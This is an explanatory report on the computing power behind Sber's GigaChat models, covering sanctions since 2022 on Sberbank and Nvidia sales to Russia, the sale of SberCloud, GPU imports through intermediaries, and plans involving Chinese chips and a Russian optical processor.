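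The formula also counts only the final run. The GigaChat team refined its method for version 3.5 in more than 1,500 experiments. If each had taken an hour on all of Neo, together they would have taken two months. Generating the synthetic text also takes computing time, about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 30 billion active parameters would therefore need 39 days on Neo to generate 5.5 trillion tokens, even at the same 40 per cent.

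Serving users also takes computing power. In 16-bit precision, the model's 702 billion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than two DGX A100 servers can hold, so each running copy needs three. All of Neo could run 33 copies, but that would leave nothing for training or for the customers who rent the machine.

### Signs of newer GPUs

The number format of GigaChat 3.5 is more direct evidence than the training time. The GigaChat team writes in the model card that it trained the model "in native FP8 across all training stages". Neo's A100s can't calculate in FP8, an 8-bit format. They can store numbers in FP8 and convert them to 16 bits before each calculation, but this saves only memory, and "native" would be an odd word for it. The team also wrote its own FP8 programs in Nvidia's CUDA. Sber therefore probably trained GigaChat 3.5 on Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation or later.

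The team had access to such GPUs. Its MERA benchmark entry for the previous version, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra*, lists 32 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The team used them to test the finished model, and 32 would be far too few to train it. The entry doesn't show whether Sber owned or rented them.

Sber very likely has, or had, access to a training cluster that it hasn't announced. The cluster need not be large by Western standards. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 1,000 H100s could do the 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train GigaChat 3 Ultra in three months, and 500 could do them in six. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would have two and a half times the 16-bit speed of Christofari and Neo together, and about 7 per cent of the speed of Microsoft's Eagle.

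## How have sanctions since 2022 limited their replacement?

Since early 2022, Sber has been unable to buy finished Nvidia servers with Nvidia's support, as it did for both Christofari machines. Newer Nvidia GPUs still reach Russia, and Cloud.ru rents some of them out. Sanctions have made a replacement slower and more expensive to build and given the builder good reason not to publicize it, but they haven't made one impossible.

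### The restrictions of 2022

The United States restricted exports to Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) requires a licence for anything in categories 3 to 9 of the American control list, which include electronics, computers and telecommunications, and officials are to refuse almost every application. The rule also covers goods that other countries make with American technology, re-exports through third countries, and transfers inside Russia. Formally, a Russian company would need an American licence even to buy a used DGX server from another Russian company. State-owned companies such as Sberbank cannot use one of the few exceptions, which covers certain encryption products.

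The European Union, Britain, Japan and three other countries announced similar controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022).

Financial sanctions began on the same day, when the U.S. Treasury (2022) cut Sberbank off from correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to pay in dollars. On 6 April the U.S. Treasury (2022) imposed full blocking sanctions, which freeze Sberbank's American assets and forbid Americans to provide it with funds, goods or services. Britain had sanctioned the bank on 1 March, according to a notice from the Government of Jersey, and froze its assets in April, according to RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022). The European Union removed Sberbank from the SWIFT payment-messaging system in June 2022 and froze its assets in July.

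Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, even though the American rule then covered only some of its products, as DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel* pointed out. In September the US government banned sales of the most powerful Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Russia and China, according to Kholodnova in *The technology company "Nvidia" has finally left Russia*. On 3 October Nvidia announced that it was ceasing all activities in Russia and offered its staff there jobs in other countries, Lee (2022) reported in *Nvidia says it is ceasing all activities in Russia, relocating employees*. Leaving cost Nvidia little, since Russia accounted for about 2 per cent of its sales.

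### What this means for the machines

The export rule and Nvidia's halt cut off the official supply of new servers, network equipment and spare parts. When an A100 in Neo fails, engineers have to use a spare from stock, take one from another server or find a dealer outside Nvidia's control. The machines therefore tend to lose capacity or become more expensive to maintain each year.

Software support lasted somewhat longer. The February 2022 rule allows software updates for Russian subsidiaries and joint ventures of Western companies, which doesn't help Sber. In October 2024 Nvidia blocked users in Russia and Belarus from getting driver updates, according to news collected by Leave Russia, a website that tracks foreign companies' exits. A driver is the program an operating system uses to control a GPU. An old driver keeps working, so this wouldn't have stopped either machine. The lack of updates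 becomes a problem when new AI software requires a newer driver, or when someone finds a security hole in the old one.

Blocking sanctions also make it hard for Sberbank to pay for equipment. Even a willing supplier in a neutral country can't receive dollars from the bank through the American financial system, and it risks its own business with the United States if it tries. An intermediary can buy the equipment in its own name and resell it to Sberbank at a markup that covers the risk.

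### How SberCloud became Cloud.ru

The US Treasury named 42 Sberbank subsidiaries on 6 April 2022. SberCloud was not among them, but the sanctions also apply to any company in which Sberbank owns 50 per cent or more. Sber fully controlled SberCloud at the time, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026), so the sanctions covered it too.

Six weeks later Sber sold SberCloud, along with several streaming and biometrics businesses, to New Opportunities, a company founded that March and owned by Tatiana Portnykh, a former representative of a stock transfer agency. Sber called the sale part of a "strategy update" and did not disclose the price. In The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sber Sells Off Digital Services to Evade Sanctions* (2022), the telecoms analyst Denis Kuskov said the deal was probably needed only to get around sanctions. The timing supports his view, as does a letter in which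 the head of Okko, one of the streaming services, assured business partners that the new owner was not under American or EU sanctions. According to Reuters' *Russia's Sberbank divests some noncore assets*, Sberbank said it would continue joint marketing and operations with the companies it had sold.

In Britain the protection lasted another six weeks. The British government listed New Opportunities on 29 June 2022, citing its purchase of Sberbank's digital companies, according to Lursoft's *JSC New Opportunities*. British asset freezes extend to companies that a listed party owns or controls, so this one covered SberCloud while New Opportunities owned it. SberCloud's current owners are unknown because the Russian company register now hides them, according to Kommersant's *Облачный провайдер Cloud.ru* (2026).

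The company first dropped "Sber" from its name and called itself Cloud. It became Cloud.ru on 1 July 2023, according to a Cloud.ru contract notice, which also lists new web and e-mail addresses to replace those at sbercloud.ru.

It is less clear whether any government has since sanctioned Cloud.ru by name. Ukrainian News' *US relieves half of russia's data centers of technology and dollars* reported American sanctions on several Russian data-centre operators, including 3data, but did not mention Cloud.ru. Bitshield's *Дата-центры Cloud.ru* reports that industry surveys link 3data's sites to Cloud.ru, so sanctions probably affect some of Cloud.ru's landlords. The post, from December 2026, still counts two supercomputers among the company's equipment.

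### What neighbouring countries bought

The TOP500 has listed no new Linpack score for either Christofari since its first, and no successor has appeared. Submission is voluntary, so this alone is weak evidence that Sber hasn't built one. But several buyers near Russia, or with roots there, have listed newer machines since then. The GPU counts below are again calculated by dividing core counts.

| System | GPUs | Rmax (petaflop/s) | H100-equivalents |
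|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari and Neo together | 1,200 V100 and 792 A100 | 18.62 | 400 |
| Alem.Cloud (Kazakhstan) | 464 H200 | 20.48 | 464 |
| AI-Farabium (Kazakhstan) | about 400 H200 | 17.93 | about 400 |
| digital.uz (Uzbekistan) | 128 B200 | 4.45 | about 290 |
| Nebius (Dutch company) | 4,992 H200 | 202.40 | 4,992 |

The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. The scores for the three Central Asian machines come from OpenNET, and the Nebius score comes from TOP500.

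Kazakhstan, whose economy is much smaller than Russia's, has two clusters that each roughly match the two Sber machines combined. Uzbekistan's digital.uz has a Linpack score little more than a third of Neo's, but it is probably faster than Neo in 16-bit arithmetic because its Nvidia B200 chips are designed for low-precision work.

Nebius is the most telling comparison because it grew out of the same company as Yandex's Russian business. Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian operations in 2024 and kept a data centre in Finland, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex sells Russian assets, hopes shares can resume trading on Nasdaq*. The parent, renamed Nebius, listed a machine a year later with more than twelve times the 16-bit speed of Sber's pair. Yandex's Russian business has listed no new machine since 2021. Nebius could order directly from Nvidia, but it also had access to Western investors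 and customers, so chip sanctions explain only part of the difference.

### Newer GPUs inside Russia

Russian buyers have nevertheless obtained GPUs that Nvidia released after it stopped selling in Russia. In July 2026 two Russian engineering firms announced a cluster of 22 servers with H100s for an unnamed bank among the country's ten largest, according to ServerNews' *«АМДтехнологии» и «Е-Флопс» развернули «двухконтурный» суперкомпьютер для ИИ- и HPC-задач* (2026). Its 14,080 gigabytes of GPU memory correspond to 176 H100s, which have 44 per cent of the two Christofaris' combined 16-bit speed. The design has room for 42 servers, which would hold 336 H100s.

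That cluster is also an example of a Russian machine missing from the TOP500. At the same speed per GPU as Italy's NeXXt AI Factory, it should reach about 8 petaflop/s in Linpack, more than the first Christofari. The bank has split the cluster into two parts, one of them cut off from the internet, and would have to connect them to get that score.

Universities have fewer of the newer Nvidia GPUs. HSE University's *HPC Cluster "cHARISMa"* lists 20 H200s and 4 H100s, alongside older A100s and V100s. In July 2026 the university was preparing a second supercomputer, mainly for AI, according to CNews' *В НИУ ВШЭ появится суперкомпьютер для работы с ИИ* (2026).

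Cloud.ru's catalogue is the best evidence that newer chips have reached the company, which runs the Christofaris. Its chief executive, Mikhail Lobotsky, said in Kommersant's *«Это не проблема одного игрока, а удар по всей отрасли»* (2026) that customers could use GPUs from the A100 to the B300, a model Nvidia introduced in 2025. He did not say how many Cloud.ru had. He said there was no critical shortage of ordinary servers, but worldwide demand for the most powerful GPUs exceeded supply, and prices and delivery times for some components were rising. October's drone attacks on Russian data centres had made the shortage worse, because more companies wanted reserve capacity. The interviewer named Sber, Yandex and VK among the companies attacked.

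Such equipment comes through intermediaries in third countries. Leave Russia lists an October 2024 report that Russia was obtaining Nvidia and AMD chips inside Dell servers from India. Buyers and sellers have reason to hide how many GPUs arrive this way and at what price. The unnamed bank's 176 H100s show that the trade can supply enough GPUs for a cluster that is somewhat faster than the first Christofari but slower than Neo. Tens of thousands of identical GPUs, with matching network equipment, would be much harder to hide, and manufacturers and customs officers would have more chances to stop them.

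### Could Sber afford a successor?

Money may be another reason why no successor has been announced. The Bank of Russia raised its key interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 and kept it there until June 2025, which made any large project expensive to finance. Cloud.ru's growth has also slowed. Its revenue rose by 50 per cent in 2025, to 76.5 billion roubles, according to www1.ru. Kommersant reported that revenue rose by only 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, when the company made a profit of 6 billion roubles. CNews' *Cloud.ru начал строительство нового дата-центра в Московской области* (2026) reported that the company has begun building the first data centre of its own, near Moscow. Cloud.ru expects the project to cost about 30 billion roubles, or two and a half years of profit at the rate of early 2026.

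For Sberbank, which holds about a third of all bank assets in Russia, a modest cluster would be a small expense. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could train GigaChat 3 Ultra in about three months. If each H100 costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and building (an assumption), the cluster would cost $50 million, or about 4 billion roubles at the November 2026 exchange rate. Even if intermediaries doubled the price, it would cost less than a third of the 27 billion roubles that Sber paid in January 2026 for a stake in a chipmaker. Lack of money therefore can't explain the absence of a cluster that size. Sber more likely has one and hasn't announced it, as the number format of GigaChat 3.5 also suggests.

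### The 500-billion-rouble plan and Chinese chips

In February 2026 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Sber might spend at least 500 billion roubles on a new supercomputer. According to www1.ru's *Supercomputer for 500 Billion Rubles to Appear in Russia*, the report relied on unnamed sources close to the bank and in the IT industry. The www1.ru article gives no site, chip supplier or opening date. The sum, about $6 billion, would buy about 120,000 H100 GPUs at $50,000 each, or 60,000 at double that price. This would be 150 to 300 times the capacity of the two Christofaris. A machine of that size would put Sber among the owners of very large AI clusters, if it could obtain the chips.

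During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said the bank hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. He did not name a model. Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely candidate and expects Sber to wait a long time for it, because ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR version. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of these in 2026, but the factory's output of working chips was low and each took about eight months to produce.

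This competition matters more if Sber wants to build a large machine. A thousand chips would be little more than 0.1 per cent of Huawei's target, and a friendly government could probably arrange the supply. A machine with 120,000 chips would take 16 per cent, which Huawei would have to withhold from its largest Chinese customers.

The 950PR is also designed mainly for running finished models. Huawei planned to ship the training version, the 950DT, only in the last quarter of 2026. Sber would also have to rewrite the GigaChat team's FP8 programs, because they are written in Nvidia's CUDA, which doesn't run on Huawei's chips.

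In April 2026 Cloud.ru was testing Russian and Chinese servers for its new data centre, according to www1.ru. Lobotsky put the average power use of a rack of modern servers at 150 kilowatts, equal to the maximum rated power of fifteen of Christofari's DGX-2 servers.

### Element and the optical processor

Sber has also invested in Russian chipmaking. In January 2026 it bought 41.9 per cent of Element, the country's largest electronics manufacturer, for 27 billion roubles, and raised its share to 49.8 per cent that summer. In September it put another 16.5 billion into the company that holds the stake, for a total of 44.16 billion, according to CNews' *Сбербанк добавил дополнительные 16 миллиардов в капитал владельца микроэлектронного холдинга «Элемент»* (2026). The Russian government wants that company to bring the country's chip factories under one owner.

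None of this will produce a replacement for Nvidia's GPUs soon. Element makes chips for defence and industry, and Russia aims to have 65-nanometre production by 2030, Tom's Hardware reports. Even if Russia meets that target, its factories will still be several generations behind the 12-nanometre process that produced the first Christofari's V100s in 2017.

Sber's more original project is a processor that calculates with light. In a typical design, the brightness of light beams represents one set of numbers and the settings of the optical circuit represent another, so the light multiplies them as it passes through. On 28 November 2026, Sber showed a prototype that performs more than 1 trillion operations per second at 600 megahertz, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). PlayGround.ru reported that the prototype's developers say this matches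 the world's best.

One A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sber's reported figure for the prototype chip has no stated precision, and if the chip uses fewer than 16 bits, the real gap is wider. If the two figures are directly comparable, matching Neo would take about 247,000 of the prototypes.

Raising the frequency would help, but the chip would still be far slower than an A100. Sber's technology chief, Andrei Belevtsev, said in June that he saw a path to 10 gigahertz and beyond, according to Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026). At 10 gigahertz, a chip that did the same work per cycle would reach about 17 trillion operations per second, roughly 5 per cent of an A100. Sber also announced a first prototype in June, with one billion matrix multiplications per second. Each matrix multiplication consists of many single operations,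 so the newer figure, which counts single operations, does not represent a thousandfold improvement. Belevtsev also promotes the chip as a cheaper way to run finished models, which would leave Sber dependent on GPUs for training.

### Is Russia half a year behind China?

At a Sber technology conference in September 2026, Gref said that Russian AI models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, mainly because of a lack of computing power. Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports his explanation that Chinese developers can run many experiments at once, so they find better designs and training methods sooner. Gref said that Russian work was otherwise as good, and that China trailed the United States by about the same interval for the same reason.

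Gref has an interest in this explanation because it attributes the gap to something largely outside Sber's control and supports the case for an expensive new supercomputer. His estimate of half a year is also flattering for a company that can't buy chips openly. Release dates suggest a longer lag. GigaChat 3 Ultra, whose design follows that of DeepSeek V3, came out about eleven months after it. This is only a rough check, because release dates don't show which model performs better, and Sber may have narrowed the gap with version 3.5. Only independent tests of Russian and Chinese models on the same tasks could settle the size of the lag.

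The compute shortage is probably real, but its effect on the lag is harder to judge. Sber's team ran more than 1,500 experiments for GigaChat 3.5, so it was not severely short of GPUs. It could also study the designs that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish, so it could skip some of the experiments that Gref says Russia lacks the computing power to run.
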